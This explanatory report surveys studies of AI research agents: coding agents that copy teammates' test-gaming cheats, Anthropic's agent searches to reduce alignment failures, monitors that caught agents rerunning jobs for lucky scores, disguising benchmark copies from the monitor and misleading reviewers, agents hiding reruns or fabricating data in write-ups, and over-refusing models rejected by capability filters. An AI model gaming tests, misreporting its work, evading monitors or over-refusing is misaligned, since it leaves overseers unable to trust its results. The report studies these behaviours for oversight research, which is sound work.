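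Every agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

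Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. These results come from several of them:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
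| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The second row shows that agents can start cheating without seeing an example. Vaid traced this to the sentence about acceptance. When single agents read it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without that sentence. A research agent gets a similar message whenever it is told that the highest score wins.

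Catching the cheat helped but did not stop it from spreading. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that later saw a cheat in the record then cheated too. One reason may be that the rejected code still shows how to pass the test. If researchers disqualify a gamed entry after other agents have read it, some of those agents may still cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

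The habit carried over to a second problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared. Starting agents afresh periodically might therefore be a simple precaution.

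Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. In another experiment, early warnings sharply reduced cheating. Each agent saw a record of six teammates' work without acceptance labels. With one cheater among the six, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. Once a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning.

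These rates should not be applied to training experiments. The agents had no honest way to pass the faulty test, whereas a research agent can usually raise its score with a better model. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

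Another experiment produced almost the opposite ranking of companies. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated on coding tasks, then gave the models' code to other agents as reference material for new tasks. With ten references, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The nine agents in Anthropic's study ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the version before Opus 4.7, which cheated most often.

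The figures above are for a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. When the cheat was a bare command that ended the test program early, Opus 4.7 copied it in only 18.6% of submissions. Hu and colleagues think this is because the file looks like ordinary test setup that any project might reuse, whereas the command has no apparent connection with the task. When agents passed code along a chain, real solutions generally diluted the cheats over the full set of tasks. But on hard tasks, where real solutions were scarce, some chains kept cheating after the agent that introduced the cheat had left.

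## Agents that optimize safety benchmarks

The agents on the weak-to-strong problem were trying to make a student model more accurate. In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which teams of agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time. The metric measured a model's conduct, such as how often it lies, flatters a user or helps with a harmful request.

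The study's first version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that public benchmarks already measure. Its abstract changes "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" and adds that the human researchers' competing entries were "one-shot". The later version also replaces a contrast between an objective benchmark and a fallible human with the more modest claim that the researchers fixed the evaluations in advance. The experiments and main results are the same, and the narrower wording fits them better.

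### How the teams worked

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped rising. They started with a survey of published methods written by four other agents. Each agent chose an idea, described it and wrote a training program. After a monitoring model approved the code, the program trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the agents shared scores and code on a leaderboard and a forum.

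The target models were small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and agents could not use a stronger model to write training data. Most methods therefore trained a model partly on its own answers. Gemma-2-2B, for example, states a fact correctly when asked plainly but may repeat a falsehood under pressure. The winning method for reducing deception collected the model's plain answers and trained it to give the same ones under pressure. It also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

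The agents knew which benchmarks counted and how the untrained model scored on them, but the evaluator never showed them any test questions. Because the benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, keeping the questions out of the training data depended on a rule enforced by a monitor. For each failure, the evaluator also kept one additional benchmark hidden from the agents, in an account that only the evaluator could read.

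After the search, the researchers tested selected methods with Petri, an automated auditing tool. In a Petri audit, one Claude model invents a scenario and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. Another rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest.

### A score that requires progress on every benchmark

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

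closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. The overall result is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product.

Suppose the untrained model scores 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on three benchmarks, and training raises these to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.70. The method has closed 0.50, 0.60 and 0.25 of the three gaps, and the geometric mean is

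(0.50 × 0.60 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 0.42

If the third score had stayed at 0.60, the geometric mean would be zero, while an ordinary average would still be 0.37. An agent therefore can't score well by improving on the easy benchmarks and ignoring the hard one.

The drawback is that luck strongly affects scores near zero, so low positive scores on such a leaderboard mean very little. If the third benchmark has 200 questions, one extra correct answer closes 1.25% of its gap and raises the overall result from zero to about 16%.

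### What the agents achieved

The charts in the first version by Chen and colleagues give the best result for each failure:

| Failure | Conduct the agents tried to reduce | Methods | Possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false, under pressure | 162 | 82% |
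| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 149 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in a misleading wrapper | 150 | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 169 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions for needless advantage | 125 | 41% |
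| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 177 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 216 | 26% |

The shortest search produced the highest result, and the longest produced the lowest. The sycophancy result may understate the improvement, because one low score sharply reduces a geometric mean. The winner closed 67.7% of the gap on one of its three benchmarks and 33.3% on another. Its overall result of 26.4% implies that it closed only about 8% on the third.

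The results depended heavily on what the agents could edit. In further sycophancy searches, agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning reached 4.5% when they could construct any data they liked and 6.0% when they could use only public datasets. Allowing one extra technique, in which the model also learns from a frozen copy of itself, raised the result to 18.7%. Each search included at least 150 methods, so a lack of candidates does not explain the restricted agents' lower results, but each kind of search was run only once.

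Because of the winner's curse, the results in the table are somewhat too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples each. If 150 equally good methods each raised accuracy from 50% to 70% on four benchmarks of that size, and their errors were independent, the best combined score would be nearly 9 points too high. The real effect should be smaller because the models are similar. Luck might therefore account for up to a third of the result on sycophancy, but only a small part of the 82% on deception.

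Results on the hidden benchmarks confirm that much of the improvement was real. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is a clean test because nobody had used the hidden scores to choose that method. For the later tests, the researchers picked the leading method with the best hidden score. As they point out, the hidden benchmark then served as a validation set, so the Petri audits became the independent check. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation.

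The researchers also used each chosen method to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the hidden benchmark remained. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is still small.

### The top half of the leaderboard

For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations each:

| Method | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
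|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the audit, methods from the middle of the leaderboard did much better than those at the bottom, but methods at the top did almost no better than those in the middle. On deception, the winner did no better than a method from the middle. The bottom method did worse than no training at all, although its benchmark score was positive.

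Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may stop being informative beyond a certain score, models this small may be close to their limit, or audit results may still be improving, but too slowly to detect with four methods. The extra selection did no visible harm, since the winners were about as safe as the methods in the middle.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to write a description of a training method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The researchers trained a model with each idea three times, using a different seed each time.

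The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven benchmarks. People came closest on deception, where their best idea scored 68% and the agents' best method scored 82%. On sycophancy, people scored 12% and the agents 26%. On jailbreaks, people scored 10% and the agents 67%. An agent team took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

This comparison is very lopsided, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct one. Each team of agents submitted about 150 methods, while the people could not run their ideas, see a score and try again. The geometric mean makes this worse, because an idea that fixed the problem on three benchmarks but did slightly worse on a fourth would score zero, and the person would have no chance to repair it. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero.

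The results suggest that the advantage came largely from repetition. On deception, the best human idea and the winning method took the same basic approach, training the model to give its own honest answers under pressure. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference when 30 searches that did so were compared with 30 that didn't. A fairer contest would let people run experiments too, but it would cost more, since the researchers paid people $150 an hour and an agent cost about $4.

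### What the capability filter rejected

The easiest way to make a model safer is to make it worse at following all instructions, including harmful ones. Every method therefore had to pass three capability tests: 300 MMLU questions (general knowledge), 200 GSM8K problems (school maths) and 200 IFEval prompts (following precise instructions about format). A method failed a test if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model.

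Chen and colleagues give no total for the methods that failed in the ten main searches, but they do for some additional ones:

| Search | Models scored | Rejected by any filter |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, with one benchmark per team | 453 | 48 (11%) |
| Ten failures at once, GLM-4-32B | 340 | 73 (21%) |
| Ten failures at once, Qwen2.5-72B | 227 | 90 (40%) |

In each of the two larger searches, twelve agents worked for a week with Petri audits as the metric. The researchers added filters for incoherent text, awareness of being tested, getting worse on any of the ten failures, and refusing harmless requests (over-refusal). Over-refusal was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections for the 32-billion-parameter model and 84 of the 90 for the larger one.

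The models that the filter rejected often had the best safety scores, so a leaderboard without the filter would have ranked them first. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method got 48.0, more than double the 21.6 of the best method that passed. It refused too much, as did every method that scored between the two. Its average on a refusal scale from 1 to 10 was 1.87, compared with 1.01 before training. A model would get that average if it scored 5, which is clearly over-cautious, in about one conversation in five and about 1 in the rest. On the larger model, the four highest-scoring methods refused too much and had also lost ability in school maths. These models are edge solutions because they do avoid harm but are far less helpful than anyone wanted.

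### What the capability filter let through

The filter rejects only statistically clear damage, so a search can still gain from damage too small for the filter to detect. The winners of both larger searches refused slightly more often than the untrained models, and each stayed within the over-refusal limit by 0.001 or less.

The same thing happened in the ten main searches, where IFEval scores fell for all ten winners, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to pass, because with 200 prompts the two intervals overlap until the drop reaches roughly 11 to 13 points. But if training had no real effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The winner for reward hacking, which had the highest safety result, also lost 10 points on school maths.

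Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as improving the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", but these figures contradict that claim. Chen and colleagues more carefully describe the filter as ruling out a collapse. A stricter filter would be easy to build. Testing the difference between the two scores directly, instead of checking whether their intervals overlap, would detect falls of about 8 to 10 points with the same prompts. Using more prompts would detect smaller falls.

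### Searches on a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues used several benchmarks for each failure because they expected a method that improved scores on all of them to work more generally. To test this, they gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not worked on, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, meaning the model got worse.

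They conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark, but their own chart shows that it also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for this failure. InjecAgent tests agents that use tools, so it is not an obvious near-copy of the benchmark the team had used. The method's gains evidently carry over to some kinds of prompt injection but not others.

The jailbreak experiment was larger and had a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark, and every team made good progress on its own benchmark. Each team's winner was also scored on three benchmarks the team had not used, and its average change there was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

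Using a single benchmark also rewarded refusal more. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, methods that the over-refusal filter rejected closed an average of 80.1% of the gap, while methods it accepted closed 28.6%. In the most extreme case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

These results support using several benchmarks, though neither experiment separates the effect of using more benchmarks from the effect of their content. In the recitation study and the computer-use search, the validation set had too few independent cases of whatever had to generalise. Here, a benchmark may contain hundreds of requests, but they all come from one source and use similar wording, so they are closer to a single case as a measure of general honesty or caution.

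### Descriptions written before the results

Before training, an agent had to write a mini-paper about its method. It covered why the method should work, at least five earlier works, the loss function, the data and the settings. The system then froze this text and published it with the score, so an agent could not invent a new explanation after seeing which method won. A person could also find out what a method did without reading its code.

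A frozen description is less informative about why a method won. By the time a team wrote its hundredth mini-paper, its agents could see the scores of many similar methods, so only the result of the latest version was unknown. The winner's explanation is also one of about 150, and a method can score well even if its explanation is wrong. Many methods had several parts, and their complexity, as rated by a Claude model, rose during every search. Finding out which parts helped would require further experiments that remove one part at a time.

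Two monitors checked each method before training. One, running Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected it if the training data came from the agent, a larger model or any benchmark. The other compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if it found an important difference or omission. The evaluator scored only the exact code they had approved.

The monitors check the program and cannot predict how the trained model will behave, so a program that does not cheat can still teach a model to refuse too much. The monitors also have to decide when new data is too similar to a benchmark, and there is no clear boundary. The mini-paper on the winning deception method cites IFEval, one of the three capability tests, as the basis for the automatically checkable format instructions in its training data, but also claims to imitate no benchmark. Training on such instructions is a reasonable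 way to preserve a model's ability to follow instructions, but it could raise the IFEval score more than the ability itself. Even with this training, the score fell by about ten points.

### Attempts to cheat

After the searches, Claude Sonnet 5 read the full record of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning. It split each record into pieces and rated each piece from 1 (no suspicion) to 5 (a completed cheat). Claude Opus 4.8 then read every suspicious record in full. Together they confirmed cheating in 39 records, or 2.4%. Some attempts fell into more than one category:

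- In 26, an agent scored the same method again in the hope of a luckier result, much like the seed-hunting on the weak-to-strong problem. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, an agent created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, while trying to keep the monitor from noticing.
- In 8, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules.

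No confirmed cheat became a reported method, and only one reached the top three of its leaderboard. It was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. Excluding reruns, about 1% of the records contained an attempt to copy a benchmark or mislead the reviewer. That rate is low, but in those cases the agents knew about the rule and planned to get around it.

Reruns are the easiest kind of cheating to define because the method stays the same. An agent that changes one unimportant setting also gets another chance at a lucky score, but nobody would call that cheating. Lucky scores from such changes probably affected the leaderboards more than the 26 reruns did.

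The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors found. The researchers did not plant known cheats to measure how many the monitors would miss, and Li and colleagues showed that even the best models often fail to identify the offending commands in a long record. The monitors also relied on agents writing down their intentions. If an agent had copied a benchmark's format without mentioning it, its record would have looked like ordinary research. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because the agents wrote down their intentions, but warns that the same monitor may not work on future models.

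### Training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on the kind of model that companies release. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial safety training but not most of what Anthropic normally uses. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures at once, as measured by a Petri audit.

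In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data, and training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

This result is more encouraging than the earlier test on Claude Sonnet 4, in which a weak-to-strong method gained almost nothing, but it is less trustworthy. The agent chose its dataset by its Petri score, so Petri was the validation set, and the researchers report no hidden benchmark for this experiment. The 65% may therefore partly reflect luck and adaptation to this particular auditor.

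Anthropic calls the dataset roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure. However, the dataset only has to improve ten scores, while production training has to prepare a model for everything its users might ask. The comparison would be fair only if the two models behaved equally well outside the ten failures, which the researchers did not measure. They say that the result does not apply directly to alignment in general.

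It is also only weak evidence that a model could align a much stronger successor, because Sonnet 5 and the checkpoint score similarly (156 and 158) on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

### Conduct that nobody measured

The study tests models on new questions, then new formats, then open conversations, each further from the original benchmarks. But all of these tests measure the same kind of failure, and the researchers deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that share a cause with the visible ones. For deception, they distinguish lying under pressure from lying on instruction, and they tested only lying under pressure. The 82% is therefore good evidence about that kind of lying in small models, but little evidence about other kinds.

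Fixing one failure could make another worse, but this was mostly not a problem in the two week-long searches. Many methods reduced all ten failures, and very few made any of them significantly worse. Smaller setbacks were common. For example, 135 of 340 methods made the 32-billion-parameter model somewhat more willing to give harmful help. The searches could select against this because the metric included all ten failures, but the score would not have changed if training had made the model worse in a way the metric did not cover.

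In one experiment, benchmarks and audits gave conflicting results about the same failure. The researchers repeated two searches but allowed only ideas that a Claude model rated as surprising. For sycophancy, the winner's benchmark result rose from 23% to 34%, but in the audits the new winner was less safe than the original winner and barely safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, the benchmark result stayed at 41%, but the new winner was much safer in the audits. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have preferred the worse model in the first case and seen no difference in the second. Each kind of search was run only once, so chance may explain part of this.

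Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or too rare to appear in a few hundred conversations. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, an audit of 548 will miss it about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues list such failures among the limits of their approach. They also did not test whether the improvements last through later reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo them.

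Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. One of their reasons is that research agents share weights, training processes and data, so ten studies by similar agents may all contain the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues consider their task safer than the ones Bowkis and colleagues worry about, because it uses fixed evaluations to judge what works. That leaves much less room for persuasive but wrong arguments. It does less to prevent shared errors, since Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, ran the audits and rated the conversations. If these models share a blind spot about what counts as deceptive, a method that exploits it could pass all these checks. Repeating the audits with another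 company's model would be an easy way to look for such a blind spot.

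## How closely people inspect winning candidates

Claude models did most of the checking in Anthropic's safety searches. A person inspecting a winning candidate could check whether its score was correct, find out why it earned that score, and look for other changes in the model.

Checking a score mostly means rerunning the evaluator on held-out data and looking for leaks, and a program can do most of that.

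Finding out why a recipe won takes further training, because the score alone doesn't show which changes helped. If the winning recipe differs from the original in five ways, the team can undo one change at a time and train three models for each version. Training three more with the full recipe brings the total to 18 runs. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long research tasks, similarly notes that final scores don't show where an agent made or lost progress.

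To find out what else changed, the team has to measure something outside the metric, such as summary length or the model's ability to answer questions. Somebody has to think of each test first. Nobody ran such tests on the function-calling model that beat Google's assistant in PostTrainBench.

### What the laboratories have handed over

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. People supervised the work. The estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Bias in those ratings could easily shift the 26% figure, but the bias would have to change a lot in six months to explain the rise.

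Claude also wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae. Engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. That increase overstates how much more productive they became. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. But if colleagues still read every line, they have over 45 times as much to read.

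Human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the effect of such a bottleneck:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If review takes 20% of the time and agents make everything else 45 times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 4.6 times as fast. Halving review time would then raise the speed-up to about 8.5 times. A company gains more from reviewing less as its agents get faster.

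OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the working time of agents and people. In mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. Before June, agents worked less in total than people did. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. If a researcher with the average amount of agent help spent two hours a day reviewing the agents' work, each hour of that work would get less than five minutes of review.

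People at OpenAI still intervene often. They stepped in at least once during over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The company also says that people decide which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale up or deploy a system. Agents increasingly monitor runs and give technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them. Relying on agents for this help probably saves everyone time, but it also removes a chance for a second person to look at the experiment.

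These figures don't show who chooses the winning model, because a company could report the same numbers whether a person or an agent picked every checkpoint. OpenAI doesn't report how many results a researcher examines or how long that takes. Anthropic measures how well it can oversee and stop its agents' actions, which helps catch misconduct, but a well-behaved agent can still pick a model that scored well because of a lucky random seed.

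METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from outside. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

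Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor its new metrics. A useful addition to those metrics would be how often a person examines the model that wins a search.

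### Claims that outran the results

Owen and Bye had to do this kind of checking in InnovationEval, their test of whether agents can discover a new training technique. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The agents had to beat a strong baseline, and Owen and Bye compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

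Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after comparing scores at similar training times and counting only legitimate gains. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training jobs and benefited from the luckier results. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and only for some metrics, while Sol omitted its reruns. Both also described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect.

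Someone who only recomputed a chosen checkpoint's score could have found nothing wrong, because it was the explanation that was misleading. The evidence against it was in the transcripts. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which cancels some of the benefit of using the agent.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name, but its write-up didn't mention the technique. The score is the same whether a model invents a technique or recalls it. The difference might not matter to a developer who only wants a better model, but it matters a great deal in a test of invention.

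The main comparison covers two models and one technique, so 15% is a rough figure. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports another small test, in which agents worked on the questions of two unpublished AI papers and the papers' authors graded the results. Such graders can judge both the explanation and the score, but few people know a given question that well.

### Reviews with and without the code

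*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference it makes to look beyond an agent's write-up. In its test, ResearchArena, three agents each tried 13 computer science topics three times. The agents chose the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a total of 117 papers.

An automated reviewer then scored each paper from 0 to 10 without seeing anything else. Next, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files together, checking, for instance, whether the reported numbers matched the saved ones.

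| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and results | Papers that didn't match their files | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Claude Code scored about half a point higher than Codex when only their papers were judged, but less than a tenth of a point higher when the files were included. Claude Code's papers did not match their own files six times as often as Codex's, which someone choosing between the two from the papers alone would have missed.

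Part of the drop in scores may be due to stricter reviewers in the second round rather than to the files, since the two rounds used different reviewers with different instructions. The first reviewer was also a poor judge of human work. It scored papers accepted at a major conference only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. The mismatches between numbers and the results files are better evidence, because checking them doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment.

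Many of the honest papers were also weak. Zhang and colleagues judged that half of the 117 papers had too few experiments, such as a comparison with only one seed or one small dataset. The share was 41% for Codex, whose papers were otherwise the most accurate. Even when an agent reports a one-seed result faithfully, that result doesn't establish whether the method works.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the papers was good enough for a leading conference. They did not review human-written papers with their code and results in the same way, so the study can't show whether those papers match their files any better.

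### Detecting selective reporting

A paper can also agree with its files and still mislead by leaving out failed runs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two automated research systems use test scores to choose what to report. From each of 20 projects, the researchers took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score, and asked each system to choose again.

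A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidate after those scores were reversed. The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the best validation score in 82% of 200 trials before the reversal and in 31.5% after it. It chose the candidate with the worst validation score, which now had the best test score, in 49% of trials, up from zero. Agent Laboratory changed less, choosing the candidate with the best validation score in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after. Both systems were using the test set as a validation set, and readers of the final paper would see no sign of it.

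Luo and colleagues also found undisclosed changes to the data. In one experiment, they deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% to 100% in four of 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with examples it made up, and its papers did not always mention this. A reader who knows what is possible can easily question scores that high, but a made-up dataset that gave 78% would have attracted no attention.

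To test whether an auditor could detect such problems, Luo and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects for each of four flaws: selective reporting, data leakage, misuse of metrics and a poor choice of benchmark. Half of each set had the flaw. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

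The auditor caught 67% of selective reporting cases, up from 32%, while its false alarm rate hardly changed (25% and 27%). It worked from written rules about what to look for, and the researchers had planted some of the other flaws by hand, so it might do worse on unfamiliar flaws. A newer model would probably do better.

### The time it would take to read everything

Anthropic's safety searches produced 1,601 methods. If a person spent 30 minutes on each, the review would take about

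1,600 × 0.5 hours = 800 hours

which is 20 weeks of full-time work. The training took about half an hour per method too, so one person would need as many hours to read the methods as one GPU needed to train them. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid people for their ideas, the review would cost $120,000. Running five agents on each of the ten failures for the full 48 hours, at about $4 an hour, would cost less than a tenth of that.

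The 30 minutes is an assumption. OpenAI, Luo and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues give no review time per candidate, although two people inspected every paper in ResearchArena. Half an hour is probably enough to read a description and skim the code. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) explains that a full review also involves rebuilding the software environment, running the code, tracing each result to its source and often a lot of debugging by hand. At four hours per method, the total would be 6,400 hours, or more than three years of work for one person.

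Reviewers need to read only the winning methods closely, since those are the ones someone might use. Spending a full day on each of the ten winners would take only 80 hours. To judge how much luck might have helped each winner, the reviewer would also need to know how many candidates and reruns it had beaten, but a program can count those. The main risk of reading only winners is that one of them has inherited code or data from an earlier candidate that broke a rule.

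A random sample of records helps estimate how common cheating is. At the 2.4% rate that Anthropic's monitors found, a sample of 100 records would include at least one case about 91% of the time, and reading all 100 would take 50 hours. The sample would miss most of the other cases.

Automatic screening can also cut the work. Suppose 160 of the 1,600 methods involved selective reporting and a monitor had the error rates that Luo and colleagues measured with logs and code. It would catch about 107 of the 160 and wrongly flag about 389 others. A person would then read 496 methods, which takes 248 hours instead of 800. Only about one flag in five would be correct, and the other 53 cases of selective reporting would go unread.

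### Why an agent's work may be easier to inspect

Human researchers have never been easy to audit. Someone who tunes a model by hand may try 40 settings, report the best one and keep no record of the others. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) checked published papers against 8,921 reproduction requirements from the PaperBench benchmark and found that the papers systematically omit details needed to write the code. Laboratories may keep better notes internally than they publish, but those notes may not fully explain why a researcher chose a particular checkpoint.

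Agents can record everything as they work. *The Last Human-Written Paper* proposes a format that links each claim to its code and results, and a tool that records research decisions as they happen. The records include abandoned directions and distinguish what a person proposed, what a model proposed and which experiments ran. In the paper's tests, agents given these records understood, reproduced and extended the research better than agents given the paper and its code. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) adds automated checks of whether the evidence supports a claim.

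The misconduct itself may be the best evidence for this view. Owen and Bye could show that Fable 5 had searched for checkpoints that happened to score well because the model recorded doing so. A person who reran a job until the score looked good would be unlikely to leave such a note. Zhang and colleagues could detect invented results because the agents' real results were still in their files.

Agents can do some of the inspection too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems could rerun a published paper's code and confirm its results about 20% of the time, and that fifteen months later they had almost mastered the benchmark for this task. This ability mainly helps with checking scores. To find the reasons behind a score, agents can run ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. The 18 runs in the earlier example would take nine GPU-hours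 at half an hour each. Running ablations on all ten of Anthropic's winners would add only 90 hours to the 800 already spent on training.

Descriptions can also be short, like the 32-token prompts that Bertran and colleagues tested or the mini-papers that Anthropic's monitor compared with the code, so a person can read them much faster than a log. The write-ups in InnovationEval and ResearchArena, which had no such monitor, show why someone still has to compare the description with what happened.

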